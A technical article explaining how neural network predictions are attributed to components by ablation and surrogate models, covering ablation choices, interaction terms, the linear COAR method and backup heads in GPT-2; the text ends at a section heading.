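# Linear and nonlinear surrogate models for attributing predictions to neural network components

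## Removing parts of a network to explain a prediction

A neural network turns an input, such as a photograph, into a prediction by passing numbers through many small learned functions. Component attribution methods explain one such prediction in terms of those functions. A researcher switches off some parts of a trained network, records how the output changes, and repeats this for many selections of parts. The researcher then fits a simpler model, called a surrogate, that predicts the output from the list of parts that are off and serves as the explanation. The simplest surrogates give every part one score and add up the scores, as in COAR (component attribution via regression). More flexible surrogates also represent parts that matter jointly. Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024) set out the general framework and introduced COAR as its linear case in *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling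 Model Computation*.

### Components and granularity

A computation graph is a diagram of a network's arithmetic. Each node is a function, and each arrow carries the output of one node to the input of another. A component is a node with learned parameters, or a group of parameters that a researcher treats as one unit. A linear model with *d* inputs can be drawn as *d* components, each multiplying one input by one weight, and a last node that sums the products.

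A deep network can be divided into components in several reasonable ways, and the researcher has to pick one. ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, has 22,720 convolution filters (small grids of weights that each produce one map of responses) in 49 convolution layers. All but the first of those layers belong to one of 16 residual blocks, so the components could be the 16 blocks, the 49 layers or the 22,720 filters. A filter has a name like layer4.2.conv3[53], which means the filter with index 53 in the third convolution of the third block (blocks are counted from zero) in the fourth group of layers.

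Transformers, the networks behind current language models and many vision models, can likewise be divided into components of different sizes. The vision transformer ViT-B/16 has 12 blocks, but Shah and colleagues treated each row of its weight matrices as a component, which gave 82,944. For the language model Phi-2, they grouped ten weight vectors into each component because of the model's size, which still gave 55,552. Attention heads, the parallel units inside a transformer layer that move information between positions, are a common choice of intermediate size. The language model BERT has 144 of them, and *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) describes an early experiment that zeroed each in turn and found that most contributed little.

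None of these graphs is the single correct one. Coarse components are few enough to test thoroughly, but a score for a whole block gives little information about which of its parts mattered. Finer components make it possible to identify a single filter, but there are tens of thousands of them, most of which have tiny effects.

### What to write in a component's place

A network has no off switch for its parts. Later layers take an input from every component, so an ablation has to supply some value, a point that *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) makes about transformers in particular. Four choices are common:

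- Zero ablation writes zeros.
- Mean ablation writes the component's average output over a reference set of inputs.
- Resample ablation writes the output that the component produced on some other, randomly drawn input.
- Noise ablation adds random noise to the component's output, or to the network's input so that the corruption spreads from there.

In *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, Li and Janson (2024) call an ablation total if the replacement value doesn't depend on the current input. Zero, mean and resample ablation are total. Adding noise is only a partial ablation, because the noisy value still carries some information about the original. They also propose optimal ablation, a total method that replaces a component's value with the constant that harms the network's performance least on average. Gradient descent finds this constant, usually starting from the mean.

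Setting a component's activations to zero is the easiest ablation but the hardest to justify because, as *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) notes, zero is not inherently a neutral value. Mean and resample ablation stay closer to ordinary activations but delete less. According to *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024), they remove only the information that varies across the reference inputs. If every reference input is an English sentence, for example, the ablation preserves a component's contribution to handling English.

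The choice of what replaces a removed part can reverse a conclusion. Some vision transformers have registers, extra tokens that correspond to no place in the image and hold global information. In *Zero-Ablation Overstates Register Content Dependence in DINO Vision Transformers*, Parodi, Matelsky and Segado (2026) overwrote the registers of the small DINOv3 model after every block and measured how well a simple classifier could classify images from the final features. Accuracy was 62.0% for the intact model and 25.4% with zeroed registers. It was 62.1% with average registers, and 62.0% with either matched noise or registers from other images. Zeroing alone would have suggested that the registers hold indispensable content, but these tasks seem to need only something that looks like a register. Replacement with an average can still detect dependence where it exists, since averaging the token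 that summarises the whole image cut accuracy to 0.1%, which is chance.

Mean ablation can do more damage than zero ablation. *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) reports significantly more damage from means than from zeros in convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. The number of ablated components also matters. In *Through the Looking Glass*, zero, mean and resample ablation agreed to within seven percentage points when they replaced only the components the method had identified as necessary for a prediction. When they replaced everything except those components, the network kept its prediction in 33% of cases with zero ablation and 3% with resample ablation. This is a reason for some caution about surrogates, because their data usually come from networks with many components ablated at once.

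Shah and colleagues mostly used zeros because they are common in the literature. To check this choice, they halved the activations in a small ResNet instead, and the resulting scores were similar and still predicted the effect of zeroing. This is mildly reassuring, but halving moves an activation in the same direction as zeroing, so the check provides little evidence about using means or resampled values.

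### Editing weights and replacing activations

An ablation can act on a component's weights or on its activation, the value it outputs for a given input. Editing weights changes the network's function for every input and position, while replacing an activation changes a single run. The two often have the same effect. For example, a filter whose weights are all zero outputs zero everywhere, although in a ResNet a normalisation step follows, so the next layer may receive a nonzero constant. Resample ablation, however, needs access to activations because its replacement value comes from a different input each time.

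*A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (Khemais, 2026) compares weight edits with activation patching, which replaces a component's value with its value on a chosen second input. In the paper's idealised network, each component adds a term to a running total. Suppose a component adds 1 to the output score on the current input and 5 on the second. Deleting its term through the weights lowers the score by 1, while patching raises it by 4. Neither effect bounds the other, and Khemais constructs pairs of inputs on which patching any one component flips the decision but deleting any one of them does not. In this idealised setting, the gap comes from the replacement value and has little to do with where the edit is made, since setting the activation to zero would also lower the score by 1. The replacement value is therefore a good first thing to compare when two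 ablation studies disagree.

### Why ablation is not removal

Ablating a component gives a different network from training without it, partly because the ablated network is not retrained. *Beyond receptive fields* (2026) compares the two for networks that label sequences and describes a case where they differ. A network trained without certain blocks learns to get the missing context from its normalisation layers, but an ablated network cannot, because its weights were fitted to the old routing. Measuring the blocks' contribution by ablation therefore includes context that was mostly available elsewhere.

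The other difficulty is that ablation feeds later layers values that never occurred in training. Li and Janson divide the damage from ablation into deletion, which is the loss of the information about the input that the component carried, and spoofing, which is the harm done by the replacement value. The replacement can make the network process the input as if it were a different one, or push later activations into a state that no training input ever produced. Every total ablation deletes the same information, so any damage beyond that of optimal ablation, which uses the best constant, must be spoofing. Li and Janson compared ablation methods in GPT-2-small, an early language model, on sentences that end with one of two names. For the median component, the loss from optimal ablation was 11.1% of the loss from zeroing, 33.0% of the loss from mean ablation and 17.7% of the loss from resampling.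 On that task, most of the loss measured by the usual methods came from the replacement value.

Using real activations does not fully solve the problem, because values that each occur in normal operation may never occur together. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, give a simple geometric case. Suppose a network's state is two numbers that in normal operation always lie within distance 1 of the origin. Copying the first number of the normal state (1, 0) into the normal state (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the normal range at distance 1.41. Such a departure is harmless if it doesn't affect later layers, but misleading if it activates pathways that are normally inactive.

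The damage from ablation may also depend more on a component's location than on what it computes. Kousar and Zia (2026) tested this in *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* by calculating the change that mean ablation makes to a block's output, then applying the same change with its channels shuffled. Shuffling preserves the size and location of the change but removes its relation to the block's computation. In the smallest MambaVision model, an image classifier that mixes attention with another kind of sequence layer, real and shuffled ablations did nearly equal damage, with an average difference over blocks between −0.044 and +0.016 percentage points of accuracy. In DeiT-Small, a plain vision transformer, real ablation reduced accuracy by up to 4.2 points more than shuffled ablation. Kousar and Zia acknowledge that part of this contrast arises because ablating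 a single block in MambaVision does little damage.

Shah and colleagues aim only to predict how the output changes under the chosen ablation, including any change due to the off-distribution shift. This target is well defined, but a surrogate can predict the output of every ablated network correctly and still mislead a reader about the intact one. Some of the joint effects it finds may also be artifacts of the ablation.

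### The correct-class margin

The surrogate needs a single number to predict. A classifier produces one raw score, or logit, for each class and picks the class with the highest. The usual choice for classifiers is the correct-class margin:

margin = (logit of the correct class) − (highest logit among the wrong classes)

If the image shows a cat and the logits are 6.0 for cat, 4.5 for dog and 3.0 for fox, the margin is 6.0 − 4.5 = 1.5. After an ablation the logits are 4.0, 3.5 and 4.75, so the margin is 4.0 − 4.75 = −0.75 and the network predicts "fox". The margin is positive when the prediction is correct and negative when it is wrong. Unlike accuracy, it also reflects changes that are too small to flip the prediction. The strongest wrong class can change with the ablation, as it does here from dog to fox, so the margin need not be additive even if every logit is.

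Other scores also work. For a network that classifies chest X-rays, Shah and colleagues used the logit of one diagnosis, and for GPT-2 they averaged the margin over all the tokens in a text.

### The component counterfactual function

Fix a network, an example *z* and a way of ablating. For any set *S* of components, write

*f*(*z*, *S*) = the output score on *z* after ablating the components in *S*.

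This is the component counterfactual function, and each of its values is a component counterfactual. With *N* components, a list of *N* removal indicators describes the set *S*: the indicator of a component is 1 if the component is ablated and 0 if it is kept. (Shah and colleagues code it the other way round, which reverses the sign of every score in a linear surrogate and shifts its constant, but leaves the predictions unchanged.)

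Each component is either on or off, so the function has 2^*N* values for a single example. If the components are the 16 blocks of ResNet-50, there are 65,536 values, and a researcher could measure them all. If they are its 49 convolution layers, there are about 560 trillion, which would take some 18,000 years to measure at a thousand runs per second. If they are its filters, the number of values has 6,840 digits.

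Running the network with any subset of its components removed gives the exact score for that subset, but it doesn't explain the prediction. Researchers therefore look for a surrogate, a much simpler function that takes the removal indicators and returns approximately the right score. They draw a sample of subsets, run the ablated network once for each, and fit the surrogate to the results. For every image in their ResNet-50 experiment, Shah and colleagues measured 100,000 random subsets, each with 5% of the filters (1,136) ablated. Researchers then test how well the surrogate predicts the scores for further subsets that weren't used in the fit.

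### One score each, or joint effects

An invented network has only three components, A, B and C, so all eight subsets can be listed. A does one job. B and C both do a second job, and either is enough on its own. The table gives the real margin for each subset, next to the predictions of two surrogates that assign one score to each component.

| Ablated | Real margin | Scores from single ablations | Scores fitted to all eight |
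|---|---|---|---|
| none | 4 | 4 | 5.25 |
| A | 2 | 2 | 3.25 |
| B | 4 | 4 | 2.75 |
| C | 4 | 4 | 2.75 |
| A, B | 2 | 2 | 0.75 |
| A, C | 2 | 2 | 0.75 |
| B, C | −1 | 4 | 0.25 |
| A, B, C | −3 | 2 | −1.75 |

The first surrogate scores each component by ablating it alone, which gives −2 for A and 0 for both B and C. It is exact on six rows but badly wrong on the two in which B and C are both ablated. A reader would conclude from its scores that B and C are irrelevant. The second surrogate is the least-squares fit to all eight rows, with a constant of 5.25 and scores of −2 for A and −2.5 each for B and C. Its scores show that B and C matter, but they split the pair's joint effect between the two components, and its predictions are off by 1.25 on every row. When only B and C are ablated, it predicts a correct answer, but the real network is wrong.

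A surrogate that can represent joint effects reproduces the whole table with only three numbers. It starts at 4, subtracts 2 if A is ablated, and subtracts 5 if B and C are both ablated. The last term shows that B and C can each compensate for the loss of the other.

Real networks contain looser versions of this arrangement. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) ablated single attention layers in a language model with 7 billion parameters and found that a later attention layer often then contributed more to the predicted word, partly compensating for the ablation. The model had been trained without dropout, which randomly switches off units and might have encouraged such backups. In the MambaVision models, Kousar and Zia found that the accuracy lost by ablating all blocks of one type was 3.7 to 8.4 times the sum of the losses from ablating them separately.

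A surrogate for joint effects also needs a way to choose which pairs of components to represent. The choice is easy with three components, but the filters of ResNet-50 form about 258 million pairs, far more than the 100,000 measurements per image.

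## Additive effects and interactions between components

In the invented network, B and C needed a term of their own because either could do the job of both. To measure such joint effects, write *D*(*S*) for the drop in the output score when the components in *S* are off:

*D*(*S*) = *f*(*z*, ∅) − *f*(*z*, *S*)

Here ∅ is the empty set, so *f*(*z*, ∅) is the score of the intact network. A negative drop means that the ablation raised the score. The interaction *J* between components 1 and 2 is the drop from ablating both minus the two drops from ablating each alone:

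*J* = *D*({1, 2}) − *D*({1}) − *D*({2})

For B and C this gives 5 − 0 − 0 = 5. For A and B it gives 2 − 2 − 0 = 0, so a surrogate can add their effects.

The interaction is positive for redundant components, because ablating both causes a larger drop than the sum of the separate drops. It is negative for components in series, where one depends on the output of the other. If ablating either component in such a pair causes a drop of 1, ablating both also causes a drop of only 1, because ablating one already stops the pair from working. The interaction is then *J* = 1 − 1 − 1 = −1.

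Rearranging the definition shows that *J* is also the change in one component's effect when the other is turned off. The effect of a component that interacts with others therefore depends on which of them are off. Its main effect is the part that stays the same, and the interactions make up the rest.

MacLeod, Nitishinskaya and Shlegeris, in *Attributing to interactions with GCPD and GWPD*, point out that anyone who doesn't measure interactions is assuming that they are zero. They suggest a check that takes little compute: ablate a group of components together and compare the effect with the sum of their individual effects. A difference shows that some components in the group interact, but not which ones. If there is no difference, the components may not interact, or their interactions may cancel out.

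### The Möbius expansion

Three components can have a joint effect that no pair of them shows. If all three do the same job and any one is enough, every single drop and every pairwise interaction is zero, yet ablating all three loses the job. The Möbius expansion handles this by giving every set *T* of components its own term:

*I*(*T*) = Σ (−1)^(|*T*| − |*A*|) · *D*(*A*), summed over all subsets *A* of *T*

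The bars stand for the number of components in a set. For one component the term is the single drop, and for two it is *J*. For three it is

*I*({1, 2, 3}) = *D*({1, 2, 3}) − *D*({1, 2}) − *D*({1, 3}) − *D*({2, 3}) + *D*({1}) + *D*({2}) + *D*({3})

The drop for any set *S* equals the sum of the terms for its nonempty subsets. The expansion is also a polynomial in the removal indicators, since a product of indicators is 1 only when all of its components are removed. For the invented network, the polynomial is 2·*x*A + 5·*x*B·*x*C.

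*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) applies this expansion to attention heads and shows that switching off a set of heads changes another head's effect by the sum of all the terms that link that head to the set. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) proves the same kind of expansion for activation patching, so it doesn't depend on zeroing. The expansion is exact for any network, but it has 2^*N* − 1 terms for *N* components, so it is a useful explanation only if most of them are close to zero.

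### The Fourier expansion

Möbius terms measure everything from the intact network. Fourier coefficients measure averages over all possible ablations instead. The parity function of a set *T* is +1 if an even number of its components are off and −1 if an odd number are. Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *ProxySPEX*, a method for finding interactions in language models, use the standard transform and its inverse:

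*F*(*T*) = (1 / 2^*N*) · Σ (−1)^|*S* ∩ *T*| · *f*(*z*, *S*), summed over all sets *S*

*f*(*z*, *S*) = Σ (−1)^|*S* ∩ *T*| · *F*(*T*), summed over all sets *T*

The symbol ∩ picks out the components that the two sets share. (Butler and colleagues let *S* be the parts that stay on, which reverses the sign of *F*(*T*) when *T* has an odd number of members.)

For a single pair with single drops *w*₁ and *w*₂, the drop is

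*D* = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + *Jx*₁*x*₂

Let *s* be +1 for a component that is on and −1 for one that is off, so that *x* = (1 − *s*)/2. Substituting this gives the Fourier expansion of the same function:

*D* = [(*w*₁ + *w*₂)/2 + *J*/4] − (*w*₁/2 + *J*/4)·*s*₁ − (*w*₂/2 + *J*/4)·*s*₂ + (*J*/4)·*s*₁*s*₂

The two-way interaction appears in one Möbius term but in all four Fourier coefficients. Similarly, a three-way redundancy of size *L* has one Möbius term and eight Fourier coefficients of size *L*/8. A function can therefore have few terms in one expansion and many in the other.

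The parity functions in the Fourier form are uncorrelated when each component is independently off with probability one half. The variance of the output is then the sum of the squared coefficients, excluding the constant. Removing one term also leaves the best coefficients for the others unchanged, which is not true of Möbius terms. For any other probability *a*, replacing *s* with the standardised indicators (*x* − *a*)/√(*a*(1 − *a*)) preserves these properties.

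### The best linear fit to a pair

A linear surrogate has no product term, so the question is how much of *Jx*₁*x*₂ it can absorb. Suppose a researcher ablates each component independently with probability *a*. The product can be split as

*x*₁*x*₂ = (*x*₁ − *a*)(*x*₂ − *a*) + *ax*₁ + *ax*₂ − *a*²

Putting this into the formula for *D* gives

*D* = −*a*²*J* + (*w*₁ + *aJ*)·*x*₁ + (*w*₂ + *aJ*)·*x*₂ + *J*(*x*₁ − *a*)(*x*₂ − *a*)

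The last term has an average of zero and no correlation with either indicator, so a linear fit cannot capture it. The remaining terms are the best least-squares fit, with slopes *w*₁ + *aJ* and *w*₂ + *aJ*. Each slope is an average effect. Ablating component 1 has an effect of *w*₁ when component 2 is on and *w*₁ + *J* when it is off, which is the case in a fraction *a* of the samples.

An indicator that equals 1 with probability *a* has variance *a*(1 − *a*). Each main effect therefore contributes (*wᵢ* + *aJ*)²·*a*(1 − *a*) to the variance of the drop, and the interaction contributes *J*²·(*a*(1 − *a*))². The share that the linear fit explains is

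*R*² = [(*w*₁ + *aJ*)² + (*w*₂ + *aJ*)²] / [(*w*₁ + *aJ*)² + (*w*₂ + *aJ*)² + *J*²·*a*(1 − *a*)]

The split agrees with the analysis of variance (ANOVA), a classical method for separating the effects of several factors. *ORACLE* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2025) applies ANOVA to the input features of neural networks. It defines a main effect as the expected output given one feature, minus the average output. A pairwise interaction is the expected output given two features, minus the average output and both main effects. For a pair of components, these definitions give the main effects (*wᵢ* + *aJ*)(*xᵢ* − *a*) and the interaction *J*(*x*₁ − *a*)(*x*₂ − *a*), the terms derived above.

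A component's main effect therefore depends on *a*. It is close to the single drop *wᵢ* when *a* is near 0 and approaches *wᵢ* + *J* as *a* approaches 1.

### A redundant pair and a serial pair

If a redundant pair loses 0.1 when either component alone is off and 2.0 when both are off, then *J* = 2.0 − 0.2 = 1.8. If a serial pair loses 1 when either or both components are off, then *J* = 1 − 2 = −1.

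| Pair | *a* | Each slope | Variance from main effects | Variance from interaction | Linear fit explains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redundant | 0.05 | 0.19 | 0.0034 | 0.0073 | 32% |
| Redundant | 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.5000 | 0.2025 | 71% |
| Serial | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.0857 | 0.0023 | 97% |
| Serial | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.1250 | 0.0625 | 67% |

At *a* = 0.05, both redundant components are off in only 0.25% of the samples, and the linear fit predicts a drop of about 0.38 for that case, against a real drop of 2.0. At *a* = 0.5, both are off in a quarter of the samples, and the prediction improves to 1.55. But the fit then predicts a drop of 0.55 for a single ablation, against a real drop of 0.1, and a drop of −0.45 for the intact network. *R*² is higher at *a* = 0.5, but the predictions are worse close to the intact network, which is the one the researcher wants to explain.

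The serial pair shows the opposite pattern. At a small ablation fraction, its components are rarely ablated together, so two separate scores of about 1 describe nearly all of its behavior. At *a* = 0.5, both are often ablated, and the fit has to account for cases where the second ablation has no further effect. The difference between the two pairs depends on the starting point. Measured from a fully ablated network, the redundant pair looks serial, since restoring either component recovers 1.9 of the 2.0. At *a* = 0.95, a linear fit would explain about 98% of the redundant pair's variance.

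The accuracy of a linear surrogate therefore depends on how the researcher samples the ablations and on the kind of interaction. A surrogate can also score well overall while missing redundancy. In a network made of one pair of each kind, the linear fit explains about 90% of the variance at *a* = 0.05, but it is badly wrong whenever both redundant components are off. These cases are rare, so they contribute little to the total variance.

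Single ablations can miss redundancy entirely, as they did for B and C. Gong and colleagues prove that no score based only on a component's activation, gradient and single-ablation effect in the intact network can always distinguish a backup component from an irrelevant one. They construct a pair for which all three quantities are the same, although only the backup has an effect once the main component is off.

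Regression on random joint ablations captures some of the missing effect through the *aJ* in the slopes, but it captures much less as the redundant group grows. If *k* components can each do a job alone and a researcher ablates half of all components, the linear fit explains *k*/(2^*k* − 1) of the variance, or 67% for two components, 43% for three and 16% for five. With three components and *a* = 0.05, it explains less than 1%.

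If there are only pairwise interactions, the slope of a component is the drop from ablating it alone plus *a* times the sum of its interactions with all the other components. An interaction of 0.001 with each of the other 22,719 filters of ResNet-50 would add about 1.14 to a filter's slope at *a* = 0.05. In a large network, a linear score can therefore differ a lot from the effect of ablating a component alone, even if each interaction is too small to notice.

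The derivation assumes independent ablations, while Shah and colleagues ablate a fixed number of components in each sample. This makes almost no difference with tens of thousands of components, but it can matter a lot with very few. For example, if there are two components and exactly one is ablated in every sample, their interaction can't be measured.

### When linear fits to subsets succeed

This algebra doesn't show how large the interactions are in a trained network. Saunshi, Gupta and colleagues (2022) studied a similar problem in *Understanding Influence Functions and Datamodels via Harmonic Analysis*. A datamodel predicts a network's output on a test example from the list of examples the network was trained on. Each training example is in or out of the training set, just as a component is on or off.

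The slopes of the best linear datamodel are the Fourier coefficients of single training examples, up to a constant factor. Its mean squared error is the sum of the squared Fourier coefficients of all sets of two or more examples. This holds for any probability of including an example in the training set. Fitting with LASSO moves every single-example coefficient towards zero by the same amount and sets the smallest ones to exactly zero.

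Saunshi and colleagues also show how to estimate the error of the best linear fit without finding the fit. The method uses noise stability, which they measure as follows:

1. Draw a random subset and record the output.
2. Make a second subset by keeping each element's state with probability *ρ* and otherwise drawing it again.
3. Multiply the two outputs, and average the product over many such pairs.

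A set of *k* elements contributes its squared coefficient times *ρ*^*k* to this average, so joint effects that involve many elements shrink fastest as the two subsets diverge. Measuring the average at several values of *ρ* and fitting a polynomial separates the constant and linear parts from the rest. The number of measurements needed for a given precision doesn't grow with the number of elements. A single value of *ρ* is enough to bound the linear fit's error. If *h* is the noise stability divided by the average squared output, the error is at most (1 − *h*)/(1 − *ρ*²) times the average squared output.

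The estimated error was below 10% of the average squared output for almost half of 1,000 test examples. The fit was worse for examples near the decision boundary. The average squared output includes the constant part, which any surrogate gets right, so the relative error can be small even when the surrogate fits the variation poorly. For example, if the redundant pair above is in a network with an intact margin of 4, the linear fit's error at *a* = 0.05 is about 0.05% of the average squared margin but 68% of the variance. The better fit for confident predictions may also be partly due to their larger average margin.

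The theorems apply directly to components, since they need only a function of independently sampled subsets. Measurement also takes much less computation, because a new subset requires one run of an existing network, whereas a datamodel requires training a new one. However, the reason to expect good linear fits does not carry over. Saunshi and colleagues expect high noise stability because two training sets with a large overlap should lead to similar test behaviour. An ablated network is not retrained to adapt to its missing parts, so researchers have to measure its stability case by case.

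The analysis by Saunshi and colleagues gives a reason to predict margins rather than probabilities. Suppose an output is 1 when more than half of nine components are on, and 0 otherwise. At *a* = 0.05, ablating one component lowers the output by about 0.0004 on average, so the slopes for five components add up to about 0.002. Ablating those five together lowers the output by almost exactly 1. Saunshi and colleagues prove that the gap between the summed slopes and the joint effect can grow exponentially with the size of the group. They also show that the gap can vanish on another scale. If a probability follows an S-shaped (sigmoid) curve in the number of elements present, its log-odds are exactly linear in that number. Margins resemble log-odds, so they avoid interactions that come only from saturation at the output, but not those that arise inside the network.

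### Backup heads in GPT-2 small

The best-studied interactions inside a language model come from indirect object identification (IOI), a task in which the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" should continue with "Mary". *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) explained how GPT-2 small does this with a circuit, a set of components that together produce a behaviour, made up of 26 attention heads in seven classes. Name mover heads write the correct name to the output, and backup name mover heads contribute more when the name movers are turned off. The usual output score is the logit of the correct name minus the logit of the other name.

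Gong and colleagues found that ablating the three name movers lowered the score only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the direct contribution of the eight backups rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Ablating the name movers and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects. Holding the backups at their normal outputs while the name movers were ablated lowered the score by a further 0.57, which shows that the backups' response prevents some of the damage.

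Ablating one head at a time does little to identify the backup heads. Gong and colleagues ranked the heads by single-ablation effect and measured how well the ranking separated the known backups from the rest. It scored 0.603, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Ranking heads by how much their effect grows once the name movers are ablated scored 0.941, but this requires knowing the name movers in advance.

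Vaidyanathan and colleagues found less consistent interactions in the same circuit. They replaced each head's output with its output on a paired prompt in which no name is repeated. The effect of one backup, head 2 of layer 10, rose from 0.05 to 0.31 when the name movers were also ablated, an interaction of 0.26. But three of the four backups that behave most like name movers had interactions of at most 0.02 with the name movers. Gong and colleagues zeroed heads instead, so the choice of replacement value may account for some of the difference. Heads labeled as backups don't all have large interactions with the name movers under every kind of ablation.

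The circuit also contains serial pairs, in which one head detects that a name has been repeated and another uses this information to steer the name movers away from that name. Vaidyanathan and colleagues tested 36 such pairs, and all had negative interactions, from −0.004 to −0.503.

*The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) treats the non-additive effects of ablating groups of heads as evidence of redundancy. Serial components are also non-additive, so this reading depends on the sign of the interaction, and the sign alone doesn't identify the mechanism. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that ablating the 26 circuit heads lowered the score by 4.75, while ablating all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. Ablating the other 118 heads alone lowered it by 1.44, so the interaction between the two groups is about −2.5. In a simple chain, ablating the other heads after the circuit would leave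 the score unchanged, but here it raised the score. The other heads help the model while the circuit is on and push it towards the wrong name when the circuit is off.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues also explain why interactions vary with the ablation method. They bound the size of the interaction between a component and the information that flows around it by the product of how much the component's output changes, how much the surrounding information changes, and how curved the later computation is. The interaction is zero if the later computation is affine (linear plus a constant) over the relevant range. Replacement values close to the originals should therefore produce smaller interactions than distant ones, and a linear surrogate fitted to mild ablations may look better than one fitted to severe ablations of the same network.

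### Self-repair and standing opposition

The IOI backups and the Hydra effect that McGrath and colleagues reported are examples of self-repair, in which later components partly make up for an ablation. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) reports that Rushing and Nanda (2024) attributed self-repair partly to normalisation layers and partly to a small number of neurons that oppose an earlier head. Normalisation can contribute because an ablation changes the overall size of the signal, and the network then rescales what is left. Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair is noisy and unlikely to have a single mechanism.

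*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues, 2026) measured the sources of repair after ablating heads that retrieve the correct name in IOI prompts. Repair is the difference between these heads' direct contribution to the output score and the actual fall in that score when they are ablated. In the larger GPT-2 XL, ablating the ten strongest retrieval heads produced 0.97 logits of repair. Of this, 0.51 logits came from other heads and layers that contributed more after the ablation, and 0.32 logits came from copy-suppression heads, which normally reduce the logit of whichever name the model is about to predict. Most of the remainder came from normalisation.

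Copy suppression can produce a positive interaction without any backup. Suppose a retrieval head adds 2 to the score and a suppression head removes half of whatever the retrieval head adds, so together they contribute 1. Ablating the retrieval head lowers the score by 1, ablating the suppression head raises it by 1, and ablating both lowers it by 1. In terms of score drops, the interaction is 1 − 1 − (−1) = +1. It is positive because the suppression head has less to suppress once the retrieval head is ablated.

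Ahmad and colleagues argue that much self-repair works like this. They asked four language models whether statements were true or false, and found one or two neurons in each that carried about half of the signal for the verdict. They then weakened or reversed this signal in steps and measured what 81 later units contributed at each step. The contributions of 68 units changed reliably and linearly with the signal, and 52 of those units opposed it. Lines fitted at three signal strengths predicted the contributions at intermediate strengths with an *R*² between 0.65 and 0.91. The contribution of a backup that switches on only after damage should instead stay flat and then rise. In the IOI circuit, seven of the ten heads they could test also changed linearly, and all seven opposed the main signal.

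The slope of such a line is closely related to the pairwise interaction, since it measures how one unit's effect depends on the state of another. Ahmad and colleagues chose their units because they had a readable connection to words for truth and falsity, so the proportion of opposing units may not be typical. Their results cover only short factual verdicts and one circuit. Still, the results make it risky to treat a positive interaction in a surrogate as evidence of a dormant backup, because the surrogate would fit dormant backups and opposing units equally well, even though the two play different roles in the intact network.

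The amount of repair also differs between models. Gupta and colleagues compared six Pythia language models, with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, trained on the same data in the same order. For each, they estimated the effect of ablations that removed 0.5 logits of the retrieval heads' direct contribution. The smallest model fully compensated for the loss, while the largest still lost about 0.38 logits. Before ablation, copy-suppression heads removed about 1.1 logits in the smallest model but only 0.2 in the largest, so ablation could release much less suppression in the largest. The OPT family of models showed the same trend. These results cover only one task, and other behaviours may scale differently, but they suggest that interactions measured in a small model may not carry over to a larger one.

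## The linear method: component attribution by regression

COAR fits a separate linear surrogate for each example, using the effects of ablating random sets of components together. Shah and colleagues built it for networks with tens of thousands of components and tested how well it predicts the effects of new ablations. They also used its scores to choose which components to delete to change a network's behaviour.

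### The algorithm

COAR needs a trained network, a list of components, an output score, a way of ablating and an ablation fraction *a*. For one example *z*, the procedure is:

1. Draw a random set *S* containing exactly a fraction *a* of the components, with every set of that size equally likely.
2. Ablate the components in *S*, run the network on *z* and record the margin *f*(*z*, *S*).
3. Repeat this *m* times with new random sets.
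4. Regress the *m* margins on the removal indicators.

The regression finds the constant *c* and the slopes *vᵢ* that minimise

Σ (*c* + Σ *vᵢxᵢ* − *f*(*z*, *S*))²

The outer sum runs over the *m* sampled sets and the inner sum over the components, where *xᵢ* indicates whether component *i* is ablated. The slope *vᵢ* estimates how much the margin changes when component *i* is ablated, averaged over the other ablations in the sample. A slope of −0.02 means that ablating the component lowers the margin on this example by 0.02.

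The paper codes kept components as 1, so its scores are *wᵢ* = −*vᵢ*. A positive score in the paper means the component supports the correct answer on that example.

Because every sampled set has the same size, the data can't determine the overall level of the slopes. If 1,136 filters are off in every sample, adding 0.01 to every slope raises every prediction by 11.36, and lowering the constant by 11.36 cancels the change. The regression determines the differences between slopes, but their overall level depends on which of the equally good solutions the solver returns. This doesn't affect rankings, but the sign of a slope near zero carries little information, and the fitted constant is not a reliable estimate of the intact network's margin.

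The procedure uses only forward passes, which are runs of the network without gradients, and a standard regression solver on a graphics processor. Shah and colleagues sampled the sets uniformly for simplicity, and they suggest that choosing them more carefully could reduce the number of runs.

### Three image classifiers

The main experiments cover two convolutional networks and one transformer. Ablating a component meant setting its weights to zero.

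| Network | Images | Components | Ablated in each run | Runs per image | Runs per component |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10 | 2,306 filters | 10% | 50,000 | 22 |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 22,720 filters | 5% | 100,000 | 4.4 |
| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet | 82,944 weight rows | 5% | 200,000 | 2.4 |

ImageNet is a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The last column of the table shows the number of runs divided by the number of slopes to estimate. Each run ablates many components, so each filter is ablated in about 5,000 runs for each ResNet, and each weight row in about 10,000 runs for the transformer.

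Shah and colleagues chose the ablation fractions by measuring the accuracy of ablated networks and the correlation between their margins and the intact network's. Both fell as the fraction rose. Zeroing 15% of the components reduced accuracy substantially in the ResNets but not in the transformer, while zeroing 1% had little effect on the CIFAR-10 network. Severe ablation is a poor basis for explaining a prediction because the damaged network no longer resembles the one that made it.

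They then drew new random sets for each test image and computed the Pearson correlation between the real and predicted margins. This correlation is 1 if the points lie exactly on a rising straight line. A constant error or an error of scale in the predictions does not change it, so neither does the undetermined level of the slopes. The reported figures are averages over test images.

### The four baselines

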